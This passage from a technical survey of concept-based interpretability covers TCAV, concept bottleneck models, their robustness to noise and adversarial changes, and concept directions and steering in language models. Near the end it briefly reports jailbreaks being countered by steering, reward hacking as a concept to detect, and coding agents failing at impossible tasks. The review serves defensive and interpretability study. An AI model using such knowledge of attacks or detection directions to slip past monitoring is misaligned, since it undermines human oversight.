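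For text, they had one language model describe each concept and another use the description to predict the concept's activation on new documents. With the trained teacher, the correlation between predicted and true activations was about 0.5, so the descriptions accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. Stammer and colleagues name the image concepts with an automated system that can edit images to test what a feature responds to, but say that a person should still check the names. Checking by hand is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

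Discovered features can also help a team that already has a list of concepts. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) use them to look for a concept missing from the list. In their example, someone locates places on Earth by their distances to the North Pole and the South Pole, and expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. A diver who descends gets closer to both poles, which contradicts that expectation because the list lacks depth. The method searches for an SAE feature whose relations to two known concepts contradict the relation between those two, and measures the contradiction. In 50 simulations, the measure was higher on a round Earth, where depth changes both distances, than on a flat one, where it changes neither. A high value is a sign that a concept may be missing, but someone still has to work out that it is depth.

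## Testing explanations under small changes to images

Images vary in ways that make no difference to a person. A camera adds noise, a hospital replaces its scanner, or a branch hides part of a bird. An explanation is hard to rely on if such changes alter it while the animal or the patient stays the same.

An analyst can change the examples that define a concept, the image being explained, or the values of the concepts. These changes can alter the concept scores, the predicted class, and the stated importance of a concept, such as its TCAV score.

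| What changes | Concept scores | Class | Stated importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept examples | Can move | Cannot move with TCAV, because the network does not use the CAV; can move in a post-hoc CBM | Can move |
| The image | Can move | Can move | Can move |
| Concept values | The analyst sets them | Can move | Can move |

A test that records only the predicted class misses much of this. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) show a knee x-ray deliberately altered, too slightly to see, so that a CBM reports a severe bone spur but still predicts the same grade. This is possible because many combinations of concept scores lead to the same class. In the zebra CBM from an earlier section, lowering "hooved" from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the zebra score from 4.2 to 3.6 and the horse score from 1.2 to 0, so the model still predicts "zebra"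 although its explanation now describes an animal without hooves.

### Noise on the concept images

Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, tested how noise in the concept images affects TCAV. They added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by a random amount, to 40 photographs of striped things. They fitted CAVs with and without the noise, each time against 70 sets of 50 random images, and measured the effect of stripes on the class "zebra" in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet).

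Their score is the average of the sensitivities S(x) over the zebra images, not the share above 0, so it also reflects the size of the effect.

| Layer | Original striped images | Striped images with noise |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.61 ± 0.02 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.02 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.03 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |

The score falls by 31% at mixed3b and by 12% at mixed3a. At the other two layers, the change is smaller than the reported spread. All the scores remain well above zero, so stripes still appear to help when the images are noisy. But mixed3b stands out only without noise, so noisy images would give a different answer about where in the network stripes matter most.

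Brown and Kvinge conclude that concept-based methods are brittle even when nobody attacks them. The table supports this for one concept and one class, but part of the shift may come from adding noise to the striped images and not to the random ones. The linear classifier could then separate the two sets partly by their noise, which would make the CAV point partly towards "noisy". Adding the same noise to both sets would show how much this matters. Brown and Kvinge also don't state how strong the noise was, which makes it hard to compare with the noise of an ordinary camera.

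Deliberate tampering with the concept images does more damage. It can make stripes look unimportant for recognizing zebras, or corgis look important for recognizing honeycombs. Analysts often reuse one set of concept images, so they should keep a protected copy.

### Whether concept scores depend on the right part of the image

A model that predicts the colour of a bird's tail should base its prediction on the tail. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) call this property locality in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*. A concept's local region is the smallest part of the image that is enough to determine the concept, and a model respects locality if changes outside this region do not change the concept score.

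They tested this by covering parts of photographs in black. On CUB, they covered pixels within a distance of up to 30% of the image width from the centre of a body part, except those closer to another part. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they covered the box around an object. They measured how much a concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when they covered its own region and when they covered an unrelated concept's region. The probabilistic CBM in the table represents each concept by a distribution of vectors instead of a single number.

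| Dataset | Model | Movement with the concept's own region covered | Movement with another region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

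For birds, the choice of which region to cover makes almost no difference. In one photograph, the model still predicts the tail colour when the tail is no longer visible. Raman and colleagues explain that it infers the colour from the body and head.

CUB's species-wide labels encourage this, since a model can get a crow's tail colour right just by recognising the species. COCO's labels describe the objects in each photograph. On COCO, the standard CBM's score changes about one and a half times as much when the relevant region is covered as when a different one is, which is better but still far from locality.

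The comparison between the last two columns is more informative than the size of the score changes. Most of the 112 bird attributes are absent from any one bird, and covering part of the picture can do little to change a score already close to zero. Small changes also don't prove locality, since a model that ignored the image would have zeros in both columns. The probabilistic CBM has values close to zero in both columns on birds.

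Raman and colleagues also made images in which each position holds a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so that no shape helps predict another. CBMs with three to seven layers learned these concepts perfectly. Yet changes outside a concept's region, found by a worst-case search, moved its score by at least 0.4 on average in every model, and by more than 0.9 in those with seven layers. Adding layers increased this shift even when the number of weights stayed the same. Neither penalizing large weights nor training on altered images brought the shift much below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

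The search doesn't limit changes outside the region, so it can produce unrealistic images. Masking gives a much better result for the seven-layer model on the same shapes. In the results table, the model's score changes by 0.50 when the right shape is covered and by 0.05 when another shape is, although according to the caption, this test was left out for the synthetic images. If the figures are right, the model responds sensibly when a shape is covered but is still vulnerable to extreme changes elsewhere in the image.

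A further test uses only images from the dataset and measures the largest difference between a concept's scores in two images where the concept has the same true value. Training on more combinations of concepts reduced this difference. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 for the synthetic shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. But two birds with black tails can have tails of different shapes, so this test does not isolate the effect of the rest of the image.

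Raman and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a model can ignore the right region and still be accurate. Suppose a model knows s other attributes, each of which has a value that occurs in at least a share β of the images and predicts the tail colour with an error of at most α. Then some rule predicts the tail colour from those attributes alone with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s.

With five such attributes, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The second term is the chance that none of the clues is present, and it equals β⁵ only if the clues occur independently, which bird attributes often do not. Even when the formula doesn't apply, a model can reach high concept accuracy on ordinary bird photographs without using the tail.

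### The dispute over robustness

Researchers disagree about whether a concept bottleneck makes a model less robust or more. Sinha and colleagues argue that concept scores are easy to disturb. They tried to remove concepts from the explanation of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) by altering images slightly, while keeping the class the same. This worked for 62% to 67% of the targeted concepts in jointly trained CBMs on three datasets, and for 44% to 56% in sequentially trained ones. Adding altered images to the training data cut the success rate to between 1% and 23%.

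By contrast, *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024) finds that CBMs, particularly those trained sequentially, withstand deliberate attacks better than ordinary convolutional networks do.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Sinha and colleagues measure changes in concepts and compare CBMs only with other CBMs, so their results don't show that a bottleneck makes the predicted class less stable than in an ordinary network. Rasheed and colleagues do compare CBMs with ordinary networks, but a stable class doesn't guarantee stable concepts, as the x-ray example shows. Both find sequential training the safer choice in their main comparisons, although in one of Sinha and colleagues' other tests, the x-ray concepts moved further in the sequential CBM than in the joint one.

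Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify a similar problem in *Interpretable but Fragile?*: earlier studies used different definitions of robustness and different kinds of change. To compare the two kinds of model directly, they add a concept layer inside an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. This lets them change an image in two ways. A geometric change adds noise to the random numbers, though it need not move or rotate anything. A semantic change switches some of the generator's concepts between "present" and "absent" and redraws the picture.

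They use three measures:

- **Concept flip rate.** The average number of the generator's concepts that change state. Despite its name, it is a count and not a percentage.
- **Prediction flip rate.** The share of images for which the classifier's answer changes.
- **Decision function sensitivity.** The average distance between the CBM's concept scores before and after the change.

Suppose small changes to four images flip 0, 1, 1 and 2 concepts, and the model's prediction changes for one image. The concept flip rate is then (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1, and the prediction flip rate is 25%. If an image's concept scores change from (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.4, 0.7), the distance between the two sets of scores is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

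### Flip rates for birds and everyday objects

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a post-hoc CBM built on the same network. They used generators for CUB, with 15 concepts, and for RIVAL-10, with ten everyday classes and 18 concepts. The table shows prediction flip rates.

| Change | Strength | CUB: ordinary | CUB: bottleneck | RIVAL-10: ordinary | RIVAL-10: bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
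| Geometric | 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric | 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric | 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric | 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric | 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Semantic | 1 concept | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Semantic | 2 concepts | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Semantic | 5 concepts | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.72% | 0.73% |
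| Semantic | 10 concepts | 90.0% | 90.4% | 6.22% | 6.13% |

On CUB, the bottleneck flips more often at every strength. Each of the nine differences has a p-value below 0.05 on its own, but running nine tests raises the chance of a false positive. The Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 9, the next smallest by 8, and so on. After the correction, only the difference at five flipped concepts remains significant (p = 0.032).

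The other eight corrected p-values lie between 0.073 and 0.098, which is weak evidence for a small disadvantage, not evidence that the models are equally stable. Each test also uses only five groups of 200 images. The groups come from one pool and can overlap, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

On RIVAL-10, the results for both models barely change until more than half of the concepts change. The results differ far more between datasets than between models.

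A flip may also be correct. If the generator changes a bird's wing and belly colours, the new picture may show a different species, in which case the classifier should change its answer. The flip rate measures sensitivity rather than error, because the reference label is the model's answer for the original picture.

The number of flipped concepts is a poor guide to how often the answer changes. On CUB, geometric noise of strength 0.5 flips about three of the generator's concepts and changes 87.8% of the CBM's answers, while flipping five concepts directly changes 80.1%. The distance between the CBM's own concept scores matches how often the answer changes more closely, at 4.08 in the first case and 3.61 in the second.

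### Guarantees and deliberate attacks

Random changes can miss the one change that alters an answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore also use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy versions of an image and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer, p_B the probability of the runner-up and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The smoothed answer then cannot change if the list of random numbers moves by less than

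R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.05 × (0.84 + 1.28), or about 0.11. They estimate the probabilities from 1,000 noisy versions, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. It covers the smoothed classifier, not the original one.

On CUB, the ordinary network has the larger average R at all four noise levels, for example 0.103 against 0.092 at σ = 0.1. On RIVAL-10, the two models have nearly equal average R.

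For semantic changes, the guarantee is a number of concept flips. With 20% random flips during smoothing, the guarantee for RIVAL-10 images averages 3.00 flips with the ordinary network and 3.08 with the bottleneck. On CUB, no average exceeds 0.009 flips for either model. Almost no bird picture has a guarantee against even one flipped concept, so the CUB results cannot show which model is more robust.

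The pattern is clearer in tests with deliberate attacks on the CUB generator, where the bottleneck helps if the attack changes the random numbers but hurts if it changes the concept values. Under attacks on the random numbers, the bottleneck keeps 23.5% of its answers, compared with 8% for the ordinary network. Under attacks on the concept values, it keeps 41%, compared with 44% for the ordinary network, and a weaker attack widens that gap to 60.5% against 72%.

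This is consistent with both sides of the dispute but doesn't fully resolve it. Zhang and colleagues study post-hoc CBMs on frozen networks, and CBMs trained end to end may behave differently. They use generated images, so results may differ on real photographs. They also keep only images on which both models agree at the start, which removes many of the borderline cases where a small change is most likely to alter an answer.

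### Similar classes and longer concept lists

To find out why the datasets differ so much, Zhang and colleagues added 5 or 10 classes to RIVAL-10, chosen to be similar or dissimilar to the original ten. They also tried a second network design, DenseNet-161. These are the prediction flip rates for geometric noise of strength 0.5:

| Added classes | Network | Ordinary | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
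| 5 dissimilar | ResNet-50 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 dissimilar | ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 10 dissimilar | DenseNet-161 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 5 similar | ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 8.3% |
| 10 similar | ResNet-50 | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| 10 similar | DenseNet-161 | 9.1% | 12.2% |

Similar classes make every model less stable, which helps to explain the high rates for 200 bird species. Zhang and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar. The ResNet-50 results support this, but with DenseNet-161 and ten similar classes, the bottleneck flips more often at every strength of both kinds of change. It also flips more often on CUB, where many species look alike. The guarantees are also inconclusive, because neither model has the larger certified radius on all the tasks with similar classes.

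Flip rates don't consistently rise or fall as the number of concepts grows. With 10 flipped concepts on the original RIVAL-10 task, the rates for the ordinary network and the bottleneck are 5.8% and 5.7% with a list of 18 concepts, 9.4% and 9.3% with 27, and 2.7% and 3.1% with 36. The ordinary network's rate changes too, although it has no concept list. The generator and the bottleneck use the same list, so changing it also changes the test images. Ten flips also cover more than half of an 18-concept list but little more than a quarter of a 36-concept list. The experiment therefore can't isolate how a longer list affects a classifier.

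### A short test protocol

An analyst who wants to test an explanation before relying on it can combine the useful parts of these experiments:

1. **Choose realistic changes.** Use the noise, compression, lighting and partial obstruction that occur in practice, each at several strengths. Have a person confirm on a sample that the class and the concepts are still the same.
2. **Change the concept examples.** For TCAV, add the same noise to the concept images and the random images, and refit the CAV. Compare the shift in the TCAV score with the ordinary variation between random draws.
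3. **Change the images being explained.** Record the class, the concept scores and the most important concepts before and after. Report separately how often the explanation changes while the class stays the same.
4. **Cover parts of the image.** Choose images that show the concept, and cover either its region or an equally large region elsewhere. The score should move much more in the first case.
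5. **Compare with the original model.** Run both models on the same images, including those on which they disagree, and correct for the number of comparisons.

A failure at step 3 or 4 is a good reason not to show the explanation to a user without a warning. Passing is weaker evidence that the explanation is reliable, because the protocol covers only the changes the analyst tried, and rare or deliberate changes may still alter the explanation. Steps 1 to 3 also don't distinguish a correct explanation from one that is consistently wrong.

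## Applying concept methods to existing language models

A language model predicts one token at a time, and each layer computes separate activations for every token. An analyst can fit a CAV to these activations much as for an image network, although language model researchers usually call it a concept vector or feature vector. Finding examples of a concept, deciding where to measure it and testing its effect on the output are harder with text than with images.

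### What changes with text

No agreed corpus labels texts for honesty or warmth the way Broden labels images for stripes. The choice of comparison texts is also less clear. An analyst could compare texts about calm people with anxious texts, neutral texts or a mixture of other emotions, and each choice gives a different direction. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, point out that most other emotions are negative, so a vector for "calm" fitted against the mixture largely represents the difference between positive and negative feeling. They therefore define every direction by a pair of opposites, such as calm and anxious.

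Unsuitable comparison texts are easy to miss. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used machine-written pairs of texts for 17 concepts, where one text should express the concept and the other should lack it. When 31 people rated 180 of the pairs, about 63% of their ratings were favourable for "deception" and "causation", and only 45% for "moral valence". Many of the comparison texts for these three concepts expressed the opposite of the concept instead of leaving it out. A classifier can easily separate opposites, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

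A concept can also apply to one word or to a whole answer. Suppose the four tokens of an answer have the concept scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The maximum is 0.9, the average is 0.3 and the last token's score is 0.1, so whether the answer counts as an example of the concept depends on which of these the analyst uses. The model also processes text from left to right. In "The bar is made of metal", an example from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), the activations at "bar" cannot yet reflect which kind of bar it is.

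TCAV measures how a concept affects a class score, such as the one a film review classifier produces. Models that write free text have no class score, so most researchers use steering instead. While the model writes, they add αv to the activations at one layer, where v is the concept direction and α sets the strength, and then grade the resulting text. Steering shows that a direction can change what the model writes, but not that the model relied on the concept when it wrote its original answer.

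### Directions from texts that people wrote

Some concepts do have human-written examples. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used six datasets of such examples to fit directions in six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, tuned separately for each model, layer and concept. At the best layer, this method correctly classified 99% to 100% of held-out statements about cities, but only 74% to 79% of the texts in a hate speech dataset. Averaged over all datasets and models, its accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 82.7% for the difference of means.

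They also tested stability on three of the models by repeatedly dropping a random 20% of the examples and refitting. The difference of means was more stable on average across layers, which agrees with Wenkmann and Garreau's results for other kinds of data. This is a mild test, because any two reduced sets share about 80% of their examples.

### A thousand concepts from machine-written stories

Nobody has collected human examples for most of the concepts that matter for AI safety, such as reward hacking, in which a system earns credit without doing the intended task. Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write the examples, following an approach that Sofroniew and colleagues had used earlier in 2026 for emotions. They did this for 1,036 pairs of opposites:

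1. Describe the contrast in a sentence or two. For "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking", the description says that one agent works towards the objective while the other exploits the reward system.
2. Have a language model invent a situation and write two stories about it, one for each side. The shared situation keeps other differences small.
3. Repeat this for ten situations in each of ten genres and five languages, with both writing models. This gives 10 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 1,000 stories per side, or 2,072,000 in total.
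4. Run the stories through the model under study, average the activations over each story's tokens after the first 50, and take the difference of means between the two sides.

The stories cost about $500, or $0.48 per pair. Scherbakov and colleagues used them to fit directions in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

Stability was tested by splitting the stories for each pair into two halves of 500 per side and fitting a direction to each half. At one chosen layer per model, the median cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.994 to 0.995. With only 8 stories per side, it was 0.39 to 0.47, but those directions still separated new stories with a median AUC of 81% to 93%, so a direction can classify well even when there are too few stories to make it stable.

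These figures fit the 1/N rule for the variance. If r/N is the variance of the direction relative to its squared length, two independent estimates have an expected similarity of about 1/(1 + r/N). A similarity of 0.43 at N = 8 gives r = 10.6. With that value, the formula predicts 0.92 at N = 128, where Scherbakov and colleagues measured 0.91 to 0.93. At N = 500, it predicts 0.98, slightly less than they found, probably because the split keeps the two stories about each situation in the same half, so much of what the stories share cancels out.

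The direction changes more when the stories come from a different source:

| What differs between the two sets of stories | Median cosine similarity | Median AUC on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves | 0.994–0.995 | – |
| Language | 0.947–0.959 | 99.7–99.9% |
| Genre | 0.914–0.920 | 99.9–100% |
| Writing model | 0.865–0.873 | 99.3–99.8% |

A similarity of 0.87 is an angle of about 30 degrees. Sampling noise can't explain that angle, because each writing model supplied 500 stories per side, the same number as in each random half. Part of the direction must reflect how a particular model writes about the concept. Anyone who uses machine-written examples should get them from at least two models and report the similarity between the resulting directions, because comparing random halves of a single collection won't reveal this problem.

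### Finding and steering the concepts

Stories written to order may make a concept unusually obvious, so Scherbakov and colleagues also searched 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages of web text. For each side of each pair, they kept the 128 texts with the strongest signal and had another language model check the marked words. Between 49% and 54% of these texts contained at least one correct match, and every pair had at least one confirmed example in every model family.

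The directions thus respond to their concepts in ordinary text, but the search gives little evidence of how often they miss them, because it kept only the top 0.1% of texts. About half of those texts failed the check. The success rate would also be more informative if compared with the rate for randomly chosen texts, since many texts contain something formal or casual anyway.

The steering test used 24 neutral prompts for each of 1,035 pairs. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single grade of 0 makes the overall score 0. At the best layer and steering strength, the average overall scores were 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma.

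Strong steering also damages the text. At the highest strength, steering towards the second concept in a pair made 47% of Qwen's answers highly repetitive, compared with 19% of Llama's and 2% of Gemma's.

A further test used jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Steering against the directions that the attack had shifted cut Qwen's score for harmful answers from 0.527 to 0.079. Steering with random directions of matched strength cut it to 0.377, so about a third of the reduction could come from disturbing the model in any direction. For Llama, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, and random directions barely changed it. Refusals of harmless requests did not increase.

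Scherbakov and colleagues also tracked coding agents given impossible tasks. The signal for "fear" rose in all three models as the agents kept failing. The researchers warn that a strong signal can come from a nearby or correlated direction, so this result is not enough to conclude that the models represented fear or felt it.

### Stable at one layer, different at another

Henry's results seem to contradict the similarity of 0.994. He fitted difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts at every layer of 29 base models. For each concept, he divided the layers into segments around the points where the concept was easiest to separate, and compared the directions at the start and end of each segment. Their average cosine similarity was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees.

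The two studies are compatible because Scherbakov and colleagues compare different texts at the same layer, while Henry compares the same texts at different layers. When Henry split his examples in half and compared the directions from each half at the same layer, the similarity was 0.966 to 0.975 in seven models but only 0.760 in an eighth, Gemma-2-2B.

A direction can be almost perfectly reproducible within each layer and still be of little use at another layer. Suppose the direction for "honest" is (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0.285, 0.96) at layer 20. Adding the layer 10 vector at layer 20 gives only 28.5% of the intended push and adds a large component unrelated to honesty at that layer. Scherbakov and colleagues avoid this by fitting a separate direction for each layer.

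The size of the rotation is less certain than its existence. Henry measured how repeatable the directions were where the concept was easiest to separate, and estimates at the start of a segment are probably noisier. Longer segments also give lower similarities, so the average depends partly on how he divided the layers.

Henry's results don't identify a single best layer. Removing the direction just after a segment reduced the model's final separation of the concept more than removing it at the segment's peak in 69% of cases. But compared with removing it at other layers of similar depth, removing it just after the segment had the larger effect only 53% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The advantage seems to come from intervening later in the network, not from waiting until the direction has settled. Henry's August 2026 revision also withdraws several claims from the May version,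 so readers should not rely on the May figures.

Even a well-chosen direction doesn't contain the whole concept. Removing it reduced the separation by 66% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. The 66% average excludes 21 of the 493 cases, in which removing the direction did not reduce the separation.

### Labelled directions, sparse autoencoders and prompts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the same tasks, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that expressed it, and another 72 texts served as negative examples. Each text cost less than $0.00006, so the examples for one concept cost under one cent.

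For detection, each method had to recognise the concept in new texts, including difficult ones that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model had to include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. The steering scores again run from 0 to 2 and combine grades for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
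|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 92.9% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 93.8% | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 94.2% | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing name | 69.5% | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 91.7% | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 94.0% | 0.098 |
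| Word counts | 91.4% | – |

Labelled examples raise the detection AUC of sparse autoencoder features from 69.5% to 91.7%, which suggests that many of the original features had poor names. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the weak result to the automated system that named the features. But a classifier that only counts words reaches 91.4%, so much of the task is recognising the vocabulary that a language model uses when asked to mention a concept. The test can't establish that the directions capture anything deeper than that vocabulary.

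A method that detects a concept well may still steer a model poorly. The linear classifier detects concepts about as well as the difference of means but steers less than half as well. This is consistent with what Pahde and colleagues argue, that a classifier's weights also respond to signals unrelated to the concept. An analyst who wants to change a model's behaviour should therefore test steering directly.

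Prompting is the best way to steer, and its lead grows with model size. Its score rises from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 scores no better on the larger model. The comparison covers only two sizes, but the result makes sense because developers train these models to follow instructions.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that Wu and colleagues underrate sparse autoencoders. They matched features from existing autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B with the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several sites, steering with these features worked about as well as the LoRA result in *AxBench*, but worse than prompting.

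This is only a partial rebuttal, as they acknowledge. The features were tested on Stack Exchange tags such as "baseball", and only on those that best matched a feature, whereas LoRA's score comes from the original list of concepts. Prompting also did better on the tags than on the original concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier. A fair comparison would run LoRA on the same tags. The study does support the more limited claim that autoencoder features can steer well if someone selects them using labelled data, but needing labels for selection removes much of the advantage of discovering features without them.

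For the same reason, the scores of 1.18 to 1.27 from Scherbakov and colleagues don't show that their directions are five times better than the difference of means in *AxBench*. Scherbakov and colleagues use prompts that already concern the concept's theme, so the model doesn't have to add an unrelated concept to its answer, such as baseball to an answer about tax.

### Language models with a concept layer

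A team that can change its model could add a concept layer, as in the CBMs for images. The earlier Text Bottleneck Models classify a text from concept labels that GPT-4 produces. With 100 concepts and 500,000 training texts, this approach would need 50 million labels, plus 100 more for each new text before the model could classify it.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a design that handles classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts without GPT-4 labels. Avoiding these labels saves a lot of money, but the concept scores need the same checks as scores from an image model trained without human labels.

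Concept methods are harder to apply to models that generate free text. To continue "The capital of France is", a model needs information that scores for honesty, warmth and formality don't contain. It therefore needs either an enormous list of concepts or a second path for everything the list omits. If it has a second path, correcting the honesty score by hand may have little effect, because that path may also carry information about honesty.

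Training such a model from scratch would also require concept scores for its training text. One trillion tokens, split into 500-token passages, would need 200 billion labels to score all 2 billion passages for 100 concepts. People could check only a tiny sample of these labels. Fine-tuning an existing model needs far less text, but it still produces a new model.

### Who has the access these methods need

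Most of the methods in this section require access to a model's activations, which depends on who is using the model.

| User | Usual access | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, activations, gradients and training data | Fit directions, train sparse autoencoders, steer, or retrain with a concept layer |
| User of an open-weight model | Weights, activations and gradients, but rarely the full training data | The same on a local copy, without being able to compare the concept examples with the training data |
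| User of a closed model | Outputs | Write prompts and label the outputs |

Open weights are useful only to people with suitable hardware. Jørgensen and Hansen could process most of their Stack Exchange sites on a single data-centre machine within 24 hours, and some on a consumer graphics card. Henry had to leave out four models with 32 to 72 billion weights because they didn't fit into memory. All the steering scores above come from models with at most about 9 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models that most people use.

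Developers can apply concept methods to their own closed models, as Anthropic did in 2024 when Templeton and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders can't repeat such an analysis without access to the model's activations. To make its results easier to judge, a developer could publish the concept examples, the layer used, how similar the concept directions are when computed from different sources of text, and the rates of misses and false alarms on real conversations.

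A user of a closed model can't fit a CAV to it, and one fitted on an open model doesn't help because the closed model has different activations. The user can still prompt the model. In *AxBench*, prompting gave the best steering scores and detected concepts in text almost as well as the best directions. The user therefore loses little control over what the model writes, but can't examine how it arrived at an answer. A second model can judge whether the answer sounds honest, but only from the text, not from the activations that produced it.
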